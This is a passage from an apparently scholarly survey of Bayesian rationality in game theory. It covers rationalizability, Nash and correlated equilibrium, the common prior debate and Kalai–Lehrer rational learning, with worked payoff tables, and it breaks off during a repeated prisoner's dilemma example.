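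A defender of Harsanyi can reasonably reply that if seventy people in a hundred choose bottom, the table probably misstates what they want. Perhaps they enjoy surprising their opponent. Ann is then in a Bayesian game where Bob has a 0.7 chance of being a type who prefers bottom, and in the equilibrium of that game she also chooses right. The two methods now recommend the same act and differ only in how they represent her uncertainty about Bob. Plain error is harder to explain this way. If Bob wants the higher payoff but misreads the table, he is not rational in the required sense, and Harsanyi's theory offers only rough guidance in his case.

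To answer Kadane and Larkey's criticisms, Nau and McCardle defend playing left with an argument about bets. By choosing one act over another, a player shows that she would accept a side bet paying the difference between them. An outside observer can therefore make a double bet with Bob that costs him 2 if he plays bottom, and a single bet with Ann that takes effect if she goes right, in which case she loses 1 if Bob plays top and wins 1 if he plays bottom. The observer never loses overall, and profits every time Ann goes right. Nau and McCardle conclude that players who expect rationality of each other should avoid such outcomes.

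But the loss is to Ann and Bob combined. If Ann goes right and Bob does play bottom, she wins 1 from the observer and Bob bears the loss. If Ann cares only about her own winnings, the argument gives her no good reason to give up a well-supported belief that Bob will blunder.

In this game, Bob's rationality was enough to settle what Ann should expect, but often the other player's rationality is not enough. Nau and McCardle take a second game from the economist Douglas Bernheim. Ann chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

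| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Ann: bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only equilibrium is middle and centre, which gives each player a payoff of 3. But if Ann assigns a probability of 0.8 to right and 0.1 to each of Bob's other two acts, her expected payoff is 5.8 from top, 4.8 from middle and 0.9 from bottom, so she plays top. Her belief is compatible with Bob being rational. He would play right if he expected her to play bottom, she would play bottom if she expected him to play left, and he would play left if he expected her to play top, which she is about to do. This cycle of reasons can repeat forever without either player choosing badly given their beliefs. So even if Ann accepts everything Harsanyi wants her to know about Bob's rationality, she may not arrive at the equilibrium.

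Game theorists usually close the gap by also assuming that there is one correct theory of how rational people play the game, and that both players know it. If the theory prescribed top for Ann, Bob would know this and play left, and she would get nothing. Middle for Ann and centre for Bob is the only prescription they would still follow once both knew it. Kadane and Larkey's third premise is that no such theory exists. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) was also unimpressed with the usual case for Nash equilibrium. Ann will play her part only if she thinks Bob will play his, and he will play his only if he thinks she will play hers. Aumann judged this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and went on to derive a looser kind of equilibrium from a common prior.

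General criteria for priors do not settle what Ann should believe about Bob either. If she applies the principle of indifference directly to Bob's three acts, middle is worth 4.33 and top and bottom are worth 3 each, so she makes the equilibrium choice. But she gives centre a probability of only one third, while the equilibrium belief is that Bob will certainly play it. In the two-by-two game, the same principle makes left and right worth 1.5 each, so it gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question the assumption that she must have a prior. They argue that without information the choice of a prior is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. This is a problem for Kadane and Larkey's method, because Ann needs probabilities before she can maximise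 expected value.

Both sides accept that a decision-maker must treat other people's behaviour as one of the uncertain facts. Kadane and Larkey require nothing more. Harsanyi also holds that a player's beliefs should reflect the others' rationality and, when all players expect each other to be rational, should form an equilibrium. In this exchange, both sides were advising one player about her own act, and neither argued for judging a rule followed by the whole group.

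### Modelling the opponent's reasoning

Adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side in a conflict, follows Kadane and Larkey but focuses on the opponent's reasoning. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how the analyst sets up the problem as the opponent sees it and puts probabilities on everything she does not know about him. That includes how he reasons, since he may be looking for an equilibrium or following some rule of thumb. She then works out how likely he is to choose each act and maximises her own expected utility.

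Their example is a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, in which the winner pays what she or he bid. Daphne supposes that her rival, Apollo, has a simple picture of her. He thinks that a bid of a dollars will beat hers with probability (a/200)^9. If the book is worth v dollars to him, he will choose a to maximise

(v − a) × (a/200)^9,

which gives a = 0.9v. Daphne does not know v, but she believes it lies between $140 and $200 and is most likely to be near $170, with the probability falling off evenly on either side. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If the book is worth $175 to her, she should bid about $156, which wins 61% of the time and has an expected profit of $11.50. Banks and colleagues give her best bid as $161.67, but on their assumptions that bid has an expected profit of only $10.26.

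This is not an equilibrium, because Apollo is wrong about Daphne and she is exploiting his mistake. An equilibrium analysis would have required each bidder's beliefs about the other's valuation to be common knowledge, which Banks and colleagues think is often unrealistic. In an auction with three bidders, for example, two of them may well disagree about how much the third wants the book and keep their opinions to themselves. In the two-person auction, if Daphne instead believes that Apollo is looking for an equilibrium, her calculation leads to the equilibrium bid. She treats his rationality as one hypothesis among several and gives it whatever weight the evidence supports.

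Harsanyi's information can therefore still be used, but this takes work. Daphne got her beliefs about Apollo's bid from her beliefs about his valuation and his picture of her. If she thinks his picture includes her reasoning about him, she also needs probabilities for what he thinks she thinks of him, and so on. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond two of these steps except in highly structured games such as chess. That is a practical reason to stop early, but Daphne still needs a source for the probabilities at the last step.

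### When the options change, the opponent changes too

All these methods assume that a player already has probabilities about her opponents. Savage's way of deriving such probabilities is in doubt in a game, because a theorist who varies Ann's options to learn her preferences may also change how Bob acts. Sugden (1991) points out that the classic presentations of expected utility theory use games against nature, where the problem does not arise.

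Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, turned this difficulty into an impossibility result. He showed that two of Savage's less controversial axioms are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. The axioms are ordering, which rules out circular preferences, and dominance, which requires a person to prefer an act that does better in every state. Mariotti blamed the framework of states and acts itself.

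A simple made-up game shows how ordering can fail. It assumes only that nobody chooses an act that does worse than some other act whatever the opponent does, and that Ann knows this is true of Bob. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: a | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: b | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ann: c | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

To discover Ann's preferences, a theorist lets her choose between two acts at a time, and Bob knows which two.

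- Ann has a and b. B earns Bob more than C against either, so he will not play C. Against both A and B, a earns Ann 1 more than b. She chooses a.
- Ann has b and c. C earns Bob more than A against either, so he will not play A. Against both B and C, b earns Ann 1 more than c. She chooses b.
- Ann has c and a. A earns Bob more than B against either, so he will not play B. Against both C and A, c earns Ann 1 more than a. She chooses c.

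Ann has chosen a over b, b over c and c over a. No single set of probabilities for A, B and C can produce this pattern, because expected utilities can't rank options in a circle. Yet none of her three choices was a mistake. Savage's theory would treat Bob's move as a state that stays fixed when Ann's options change, but his move changed each time they did.

A similar problem arises with dominance. Suppose act f earns Ann 2 if Bob goes left and 4 if he goes right, while g earns her 1 and 3. Ann does better with f whichever way Bob goes, so f dominates g. But suppose Bob's best response to f is left and his best response to g is right. Ann then gets 2 if Bob knows that f is her only available act, and 3 if he knows that g is. Judging the acts by these payoffs would wrongly rank g above f.

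Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, drew wider conclusions. He doubted that Savage's axioms, or a related set by Anscombe and Aumann, could justify using Bayesian theory in games, and he thought other foundations at least as convincing. He also argued that if game theorists use Bayesian theory, they should prefer its simpler versions. These conclusions remove one reason for saying that Ann must use probabilities to take Bob's behaviour or rationality into account, and Kadane and Larkey's first premise depends heavily on that reason. They are still compatible with her assigning probabilities to his moves and maximising, and with the view that she should take his behaviour or rationality into account.

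Hammond's answer fits the three-act game closely. He imagines a copy of Ann who can only bet. The copy moves first and in secret, and Ann keeps all three of her acts, so Bob has nothing new to respond to. The theorist can therefore offer the copy a against b, b against c and c against a without changing Bob's behaviour. If the copy thinks A, B and C equally likely, each bet is worth 2 and the circle disappears. One of the problems the theorist can set the copy has the same possible consequences as Ann's own problem. Hammond's basic principle is that behaviour should depend only on the consequences available, so Ann must choose as her copy does and maximise expected value using the copy's probabilities.

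The reply works, but it loses part of the appeal of Savage's approach, which was that an observer could in principle find out a person's beliefs by watching her choose, because nobody can watch an imaginary copy. Hammond also concedes much of Mariotti's diagnosis, since the preferences that reveal Ann's probabilities now belong to someone outside the game.

Hammond still puts some limits on those probabilities. He suggests that a player should give positive probability to at least every rationalizable act of her opponents. An act is rationalizable if a player could choose it when everyone maximises expected utility, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Bernheim's game all three of Bob's acts are rationalizable, so Hammond would let Ann give centre a probability of 0.98, but not the probability of 1 that the equilibrium requires. He therefore accepts a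 mild requirement that beliefs reflect the other players' rationality, but does not require those beliefs to form an equilibrium.

### Predicting one's own choice

Bob's beliefs about Ann raise the question of what Ann should believe about herself. Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that she should assign no probabilities to her own acts while she is deciding what to do.

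Levi's argument uses a bet. Ann prefers *a* to *b*, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she does *a*. She can buy or refuse the ticket, and do either act. At any price below $10, she does best to buy the ticket and do *a*, so her fair price is the full $10. If fair prices measure belief, she is certain that she will do *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every choice, so there would never be a real option for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi says that if probabilities for one's own acts cannot be used to price bets or compute expected values, they are useless in deliberation, but he does not say that they are incoherent.

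The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that Ann may be willing to buy the ticket and do a together but not to buy the ticket alone, in case she ends up doing b. Levi replied that if she has such doubts, her act is not under her control, and she is predicting herself instead of deliberating. The argument can also be read as counting against using bets to measure a person's beliefs about her own acts, while leaving open whether she has such beliefs. Anyone can make a bet on her own behaviour come true, so the price she will pay for it may be a poor measure of what she expected before the offer. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists Wolfgang Spohn with Levi, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who think that a person can assign probabilities to her own options.

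Levi also uses the thesis against Hammond. Hammond's earlier defences of expected utility concern sequences of choices and rely on treating a plan for a whole sequence as a single option. Levi holds that if deliberation crowds out prediction, such a plan is not equivalent to a single option.

This also affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ann knows only how often people do what the predictor has predicted. To work out how likely the closed box is to be full if she takes it alone, she also needs a probability for each prediction, and together these imply a probability for her own choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever prediction she makes, and Ann thinks the two predictions equally likely, then Ann is equally likely to take one box or both. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. His objection does not apply if Ann knows directly how likely each prediction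 is given each choice. Likewise, a driver who thinks others will decide as she does can use the probability of their choices given hers without assigning a probability to her own.

In game theory, Levi criticizes the common prior. Aumann makes every player's choice part of the state of the world and gives all the players the same prior over states, so Ann's prior includes a probability for her own act. Aumann says that this does not restrict her freedom, because the model describes the game as an outside observer would see it. Ann has to adopt this view temporarily to account for Bob not knowing what she knows.

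This answers part of the worry. Levi allows Ann to predict her own act when she is not deliberating about it, so she could have had a probability for it the night before. While deliberating, she can also consider how likely Bob thinks she is to play top, but Levi does not let her adopt Bob's estimate as her own while top is still one of her options. Kadane and Larkey's player needs probabilities only for what the others will do, so she never has to adopt such an estimate. Anyone deriving an equilibrium from a common prior has to say when the players hold it.

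## What individual rationality implies in a game

Kadane and Larkey thought that a player cannot work out from rationality alone what her opponents will do, while Harsanyi thought that players who expect each other to be rational should expect an equilibrium. Between 1984 and 1995, game theorists proved results that settle much of this disagreement for games played once. Each result shows how players can play if they maximise expected utility and meet some further condition on what they know or believe about each other.

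### Acts that survive elimination

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, as Savage's theory prescribes, and that it is common knowledge that everyone follows that theory. An act is rationalizable if a player could choose it under these assumptions. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, arrived at the same idea independently.

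To find the rationalizable acts in a two-player game, a theorist deletes every act that is not a best response to any belief about the opponent. She repeats this on the smaller game that remains until there is nothing left to delete. In this made-up game, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
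| Ann: bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

Right always earns Bob 1. Left earns him at least 3 against top or middle, and centre earns him 4 against bottom, so whatever he believes, either left or centre has a higher expected utility than right. If he is rational, he will not play right. If Ann knows this, she can cross out the right-hand column. Middle then earns her 1 more than bottom in both remaining columns, so she will not play bottom. If Bob knows that she has reasoned this way, he expects top or middle, and left earns him more than centre against either. If Ann knows that Bob has reasoned this way, she expects left and plays top. Top and left is the only outcome that survives, and it is the only Nash equilibrium.

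Each step requires one more layer of knowledge than the last, and Ann's choice of top depends on every layer. Top earns her nothing unless Bob plays left. Even after ruling out right, she should prefer top to middle only if she thinks left is more likely than centre. If she suspects that Bob still expects her to play bottom, she may well expect him to play centre, and then middle is the better choice.

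In matching pennies, the same procedure deletes nothing. Ann, who wins if the coins match, shows heads if she expects heads and tails if she expects tails. Bob does the opposite. Every act is a best response to some belief, and the players can justify those beliefs too. Ann may expect heads because she thinks Bob expects tails from her. He could expect tails because he thinks she expects tails from him, and so on in a cycle. Both players can be certain of winning. A theorist who knows only that their rationality is common knowledge can't rule out any of the four outcomes.

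The procedure also deletes nothing in Bernheim's game from the last section. Bernheim adds that the players of such a game might be glad to avoid its only equilibrium, which gives them 3 each. They average 3.5 each if both keep to their outer acts and are equally likely to outguess each other.

Bernheim disputes the claim, often made in defense of equilibrium, that players settle into it over time. A game played once leaves no time for settling, he argues, and players who know they will meet again are playing a different, larger game. He accepts that equilibrium is a natural expectation in some situations, such as when players can talk beforehand and agree on one, because anyone who expects the others to keep the agreement will keep it too. But he compares other cases to two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals will probably both go to Grand Central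 Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, neither place is the obvious choice. In his view, whether people expect equilibrium is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

A theorist can get sharper predictions by adding assumptions about what the players believe. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, gives players numbered types. Type 0 has nothing at stake and picks at random, and every other type believes that the opponent's number is lower than its own. In the three-by-three game above, a type-1 Ann expects Bob to choose each column a third of the time. Bottom is then worth 1.67 to her, middle 1.33 and top 1, so she plays bottom, which was the first of her acts to be eliminated. She is still maximising expected utility, but she thinks that Bob doesn't care what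 happens. Liu proves that if players put standard weights on the lower types, and if these assumptions and everyone's rationality are common belief, the players almost always choose as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. Behavioural economists use that model for people who reason only a few steps ahead. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether such people are unable to reason further or have beliefs that make it unnecessary.

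With three or more players, it also matters whether a player is allowed to believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce required her to treat them as independent. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, give an example of a choice that this requirement rules out. Carol, the third player, picks one of three tickets. The first pays 1 if Ann goes up, the second pays 1 if Ann goes down, and the third pays 0.7 if Ann goes up and Bob left or if Ann goes down and Bob right. If Carol thinks each of those two combinations has probability one half, the third ticket is worth 0.7 to her and the others 0.5 each. But if she has to treat the two choices as independent, the third ticket is never worth more than 0.7 times the better of the other two, so she would not pick it.

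Allowing such beliefs seems right, because they don't require Ann and Bob to be colluding. Aumann gives the example of two players who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may think it likely that they will act alike without having any idea what they will do.

### When beliefs form an equilibrium

If players who maximise expected utility also know what the others will do, their acts form a Nash equilibrium, almost by definition. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) ask what Nash equilibrium requires when players can only assign probabilities to each other's acts. They treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do, so players need not randomise.

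In their theorem for two players, the players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what probabilities the other assigns. Knowing something here means giving it probability 1. None of this has to be common knowledge, since Ann need not know that Bob knows any of it.

Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will show heads with probability 0.6, so her best choice is heads. Bob knows her belief, her payoffs and that she is rational, so he is certain she will show heads, and he shows tails. But Ann knows what Bob believes and that he is rational, so she can't give heads a probability of 0.6. The contradiction is avoided only if each thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. In general, any action Bob thinks Ann might take must be a best response to her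 belief, because he knows that belief and knows that she maximises. The same is true of any action Ann thinks Bob might take. If we read the two beliefs as mixed strategies, each therefore includes only best responses to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium.

The players' beliefs about each other can be in equilibrium even when their actions are not. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and the loser would have won by showing the other side.

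Guaranteeing that players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium takes stronger conditions with three players than with two. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, Ann and Bob play matching pennies, while Carol chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Carol agrees about each coin separately but thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's payoffs and rationality. Yet these beliefs do not form a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium mix independently. Two independent fair coins match half the time, which would make the bet worth only 1.5.

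For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume that the players have a common prior and that their beliefs about each other's acts are common knowledge. Each player must still know everyone's payoffs and that the others are rational. In the example, it is common knowledge that Ann gives Bob's heads a probability of 1/2, so she must give it that probability whether she shows heads or tails. Under a common prior, this means that the two coins are independent. Carol has the same prior, so she must think that they match with probability 1/2, and she takes the sure 2. Aumann and Brandenburger extend this argument to any number of players, showing that everybody has the same belief about any given player and treats the players as independent. The two-player argument then completes the proof.

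These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players may also reach an equilibrium by accident. But none of them follows from rationality. The hardest to meet is knowing the other player's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they admit they "don't want to make too much of it". In most games played once between strangers, the players have no such statistics. Harsanyi was right that mutual rationality can lead to equilibrium, but only for players who already know a great deal about each other's minds.

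### Private recommendations

Correlated equilibrium is a looser idea that does not require players to know each other's beliefs. It is easiest to see in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are Aumann's, and Ann's are listed first.

| | Bob: swerve | Bob: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann: straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

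The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67 and a crash one time in nine.

Suppose that a mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only Ann swerves, or only Bob swerves. The mediator privately tells each driver only what that driver should do. If Ann hears "straight", she knows that Bob has heard "swerve", so obeying earns her 7 and disobeying 6. If she hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word. Swerving is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so she obeys. The same is true of Bob. They never crash, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No Nash equilibrium, or lottery over Nash equilibria, gives both drivers that much.

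The mediator could do slightly better by drawing the first card half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which raises the average to 5.25. This is the highest average possible, because if the first card came up any more often, a driver told to swerve would think the other so likely to swerve too that she would go straight. The recommendations must also be private. If the mediator announced that both should swerve, each would have a reason to go straight.

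A mediator can't help with every game. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A coin toss to decide who defects would give them 3 each on average. But a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so nobody would obey a recommendation to cooperate.

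Aumann proved in 1987 that rational players with a common prior behave as if they had a mediator. In his model, a state of the world includes what each player does, and each player has some private information about which state is true. If the players share a prior, and in every state each player's act has the highest expected utility given her information, then the probabilities of the outcomes form a correlated equilibrium. The second assumption amounts to common knowledge of rationality.

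The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. Suppose that several pieces of information would each lead Ann to swerve. In each case, swerving is at least as good for her as going straight, so it is at least as good on average. She would therefore obey a mediator who told her only to swerve, without revealing which case had occurred. The same applies to Bob. These averages depend on the probabilities of the cases, so Ann and Bob need a common prior for a single lottery, run by the mediator, to match both their beliefs. Conversely, rational players with a common prior could play any correlated equilibrium.

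This resolves part of Kadane and Larkey's dispute with Harsanyi. Each player assigns probabilities to the others' acts and maximises expected utility, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, and the result is still an equilibrium, though usually not a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know each other's beliefs. In the mediator's version of Chicken, if Bob hears "swerve", he can't tell whether Ann is sure that he will swerve or thinks there is an even chance that he will.

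### What goes when the common prior goes

In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. Common knowledge of rationality alone allowed both players to be certain of winning, but the common prior rules this out. Aumann uses another zero-sum game to show how much depends on the common prior assumption. The table gives Ann's payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of hers.

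| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann: middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Ann: bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ann can guarantee herself 1 by playing top, and Bob can hold her to 1 by playing left. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have told them to play this way, and top and left is the only correlated equilibrium. But suppose each player thinks they have a 2/3 chance of outguessing the other. Ann plays middle or bottom and expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, more than the 2 she would expect from top. Bob plays centre or right and also expects 3, even though their winnings always add up to zero. Each of them is rational and knows that the other is rational, and so on without end.

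Brandenburger and Dekel prove that this is what common knowledge of rationality implies in general. If players may believe that their opponents' choices are correlated, the rationalizable acts are exactly those that can occur in a correlated equilibrium with different priors. (Acts must be optimal even in states that the player thinks impossible, or irrational acts could be included.) To prove one direction, they imagine a mediator who recommends rationalizable acts. Each act recommended to Ann is a best response to some belief about the others, and she can hold that belief if priors can differ. Rationalizability therefore differs from correlated equilibrium only in not requiring the players to share a prior.

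### Betting against the pair

Nau and McCardle thought Aumann should not assume a common prior, since nobody can observe one. They wanted to derive it from behaviour, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti had done for a single person's probabilities. De Finetti imagined an opponent who can combine any of the bets a person accepts. The person is betting as if she had consistent probabilities unless the opponent can combine her bets into a sure loss for her. A sure loss shows that she has made a mistake, without anyone having to compare her beliefs with an outside standard.

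Nau and McCardle apply this test to games at three levels. The first requires that no player expose herself to a sure loss. The second adds that this is common knowledge, which leaves only the rationalizable acts. The third, which they call joint coherence, requires the players as a group to avoid any outcome in which an observer who had no risk of losing takes money from them.

Aumann's game above shows how the third level goes beyond the second. As before, Ann's choice of middle over top implies a side bet on the difference: she wins 7 if Bob plays centre, and loses 11 if he plays right or 3 if he plays left. If she chooses bottom instead, the 7 and the 11 change places. Bob's choice of centre over left implies a bet that he wins 7 if Ann plays bottom, and loses 11 if she plays middle or 1 if she plays top. If he chooses right instead, the 7 and the 11 again change places. An observer can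 take the other side of all these bets. If Ann and Bob both depart from top and left to outguess each other, one wins 7 and the other loses 11, so the observer makes 4. If only one of them departs, the observer makes 3 from Ann or 1 from Bob, and if neither does, the observer makes nothing.

Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is safe from such an observer exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The proof uses a standard fact about systems of linear inequalities to show that either the observer can find stakes that never lose and that win at the outcome in question, or a single set of probabilities gives the outcome some chance and makes every bet at least fair to the player who accepts it. The inequalities that define a fair bet here are the same ones that must hold for players to obey a mediator. The argument therefore derives a common prior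 instead of assuming one.

This improves on assuming the prior, but the weakness noted in the last section remains, since only the two players combined are sure to lose. Ann, who thinks she has a 2/3 chance of outguessing Bob, expects to gain 1 from her bet with the observer. Bob expects the same from his, so each thinks the other will pay. The test also rules out no outcome in games like Chicken and matching pennies. Every outcome of those games, including the crash in Chicken, occurs in some correlated equilibrium, so the observer can't be sure of profiting from any of them.

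The probabilities the observer calculates may also not be anyone's beliefs. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, points out that people who dislike risk bet according to both how likely they think an event is and how much they would need the money if it happened. If Ann would be poor after a crash, she will pay more for a ticket that pays out in a crash than her belief alone would justify. The calculated probabilities then combine belief and need, and financial economists call them risk-neutral probabilities. Players who share them may still disagree about what is likely to happen.

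### Should players share a prior?

Aumann gives several reasons for assuming a common prior. Economists accept that utilities are personal but are reluctant to say the same of probabilities. He explains this by noting that people ask experts how likely something is, and criticise each other for wishful thinking, but cannot sensibly ask an expert what to like. People with different information may reasonably assign different probabilities, but he sees "no rational basis" for a difference between people who have always had the same information. He speculates that Savage might have welcomed an extra axiom under which cautious people with the same information never bet against each other. His last, practical reason is that the theory predicts very little if priors can differ. In any two-player game without weakly dominated acts (acts that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse),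 each player can then expect a payoff as close as you like to the highest one in the table.

In a 1995 essay on the common prior, the economist Stephen Morris replied that none of this shows that rationality requires one. Savage's axioms apply to one person at a time, and two people can satisfy all of them while starting from different priors. They can also disagree without either being guilty of wishful thinking. Aumann's practical reason explains why theorists like the assumption, but it gives Ann no reason to think Bob shares her prior.

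Another economist, Faruk Gul, questioned in 1998 whether the assumption has a clear meaning. It seems to refer to a time before the players had any private information, when they all held the same beliefs, but in a real game there was usually no such time. Theorists construct the states of the world to describe what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. It is hard to say what Ann would have believed before she knew anything that distinguishes her from Bob.

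Aumann replied in the same year that the assumption can be stated in terms of present beliefs alone. With finitely many states, the players' beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them that, as a matter of common knowledge, they all expect to win. Ann and Bob fail this test in the game above, since each expects to win 3 from the other. Aumann thus answered Gul's question about meaning, at least for such cases, but not Morris, because two people who have read the same polls and bet on an election at odds they both find attractive have broken none of Savage's axioms.

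Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence of the common prior purely formal and suggests treating the assumption as a claim about players who reason in the same way. In the survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, Gul and Eddie Dekel say they are dissatisfied with the theorems as a justification for solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium because of concerns about this and other assumptions. The common prior is easiest to defend when the odds are public, as with a mediator's cards or a long published record of traffic counts, and hardest to defend for two strangers trying to guess how each other thinks, which is when Ann most needs help with her beliefs.

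Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, criticises a different part of Aumann's model, in which a player's strategy is a rule that specifies her act in each state. Frahm objects that the players act as if they knew each other's strategies, although Aumann says that they generally do not know how the others are playing. Aumann's paper contains an answer. He says the assignment of information to states is like a "code book or dictionary", and the rules for acts can be read in the same way. If a state by definition includes what Bob does, Ann's uncertainty about his act is uncertainty about which state is the true one.

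Frahm also argues that the model breaks a condition Savage's theory needs, that the result of a choice must not depend on what the decider would have done with different information. He illustrates this with a being who knows how a person would choose in any situation and tosses a coin. After heads, the being pays a fortune for choosing an honest life, but only if the person would also have chosen honesty after tails. After tails, it pays for a dishonest life, but only if the person would also have chosen dishonesty after heads. Someone who picks what seems to earn the fortune in each case, honesty after heads and dishonesty after tails, never gets it, while someone who would choose honesty in both cases gets it half the time.

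Whether ordinary games are like this depends on whether one player's choice can vary with another's. When Aumann checks that swerving is Ann's best act, he compares it with going straight while keeping Bob's act fixed in every state. Hédoin counts this independence among the theorem's key assumptions, though Aumann leaves it implicit. The assumption is reasonable for two strangers choosing in separate rooms, but much less so for a driver who thinks that everyone with her forecast will reach the same conclusion she does. If two players in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma are each certain that the other will choose as she does, cooperating has an expected value of 2 by Jeffrey's rule and defecting has 1. Both would then cooperate, which never happens in a correlated equilibrium of that game.

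## Learning to predict others who are also learning

Two rational strangers who play a game once won't necessarily reach equilibrium, because neither knows what the other expects. If they play the same game repeatedly, each can watch the other and revise her beliefs. But Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a possibility that started at zero, so what the players learn depends on their priors.

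### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that under one condition such players end up close to equilibrium. The players repeat a game forever, see every past move, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. A payoff in the next round is worth a fixed fraction of the same payoff now.

1. Ann starts with a prior over Bob's strategies. A strategy in a repeated game gives the probability of each act after every possible history, so it also describes how Bob will respond to her and how he will learn.
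2. She chooses a best response to this prior for the whole game. After each round she updates by Bayes' rule, and the rest of her plan is still a best response to her new beliefs.
3. Her prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy Bob is really using. This condition is the grain of truth. It guarantees that her forecasts of all later play come as close as you like to the true probabilities.
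4. If Bob's prior also has a grain of truth, both players eventually choose best responses to nearly correct forecasts. Their play then resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

The third step is the most important, and it follows from a bound in the theory of Bayesian prediction that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses. Forecasting errors can be measured in bits, where one bit is the penalty for giving a probability of one half to something that was certain to happen. If Ann's prior gave Bob's real strategy probability w, her expected errors over the whole infinite game add up to at most log₂(1/w), which is about 10 bits when w is one in a thousand. Because this total is finite, her expected errors must shrink toward zero as the game continues.

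Ann's learning is limited in two ways. If Bob tosses a coin, she learns that the odds are even, but not how the coin will land. She may also never see how he would respond to a move she never makes, so her beliefs about his response can stay wrong forever. Kalai and Lehrer therefore proved only that play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium, and for two decades nobody knew whether it must also come to resemble an exact one. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) showed that it need not.

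### Learning to cooperate, or to defect

Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues retell in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Each player thinks the other is following a strategy from one list. Strategy t cooperates until round t, or until anyone defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. The list also includes a strategy that never defects first.

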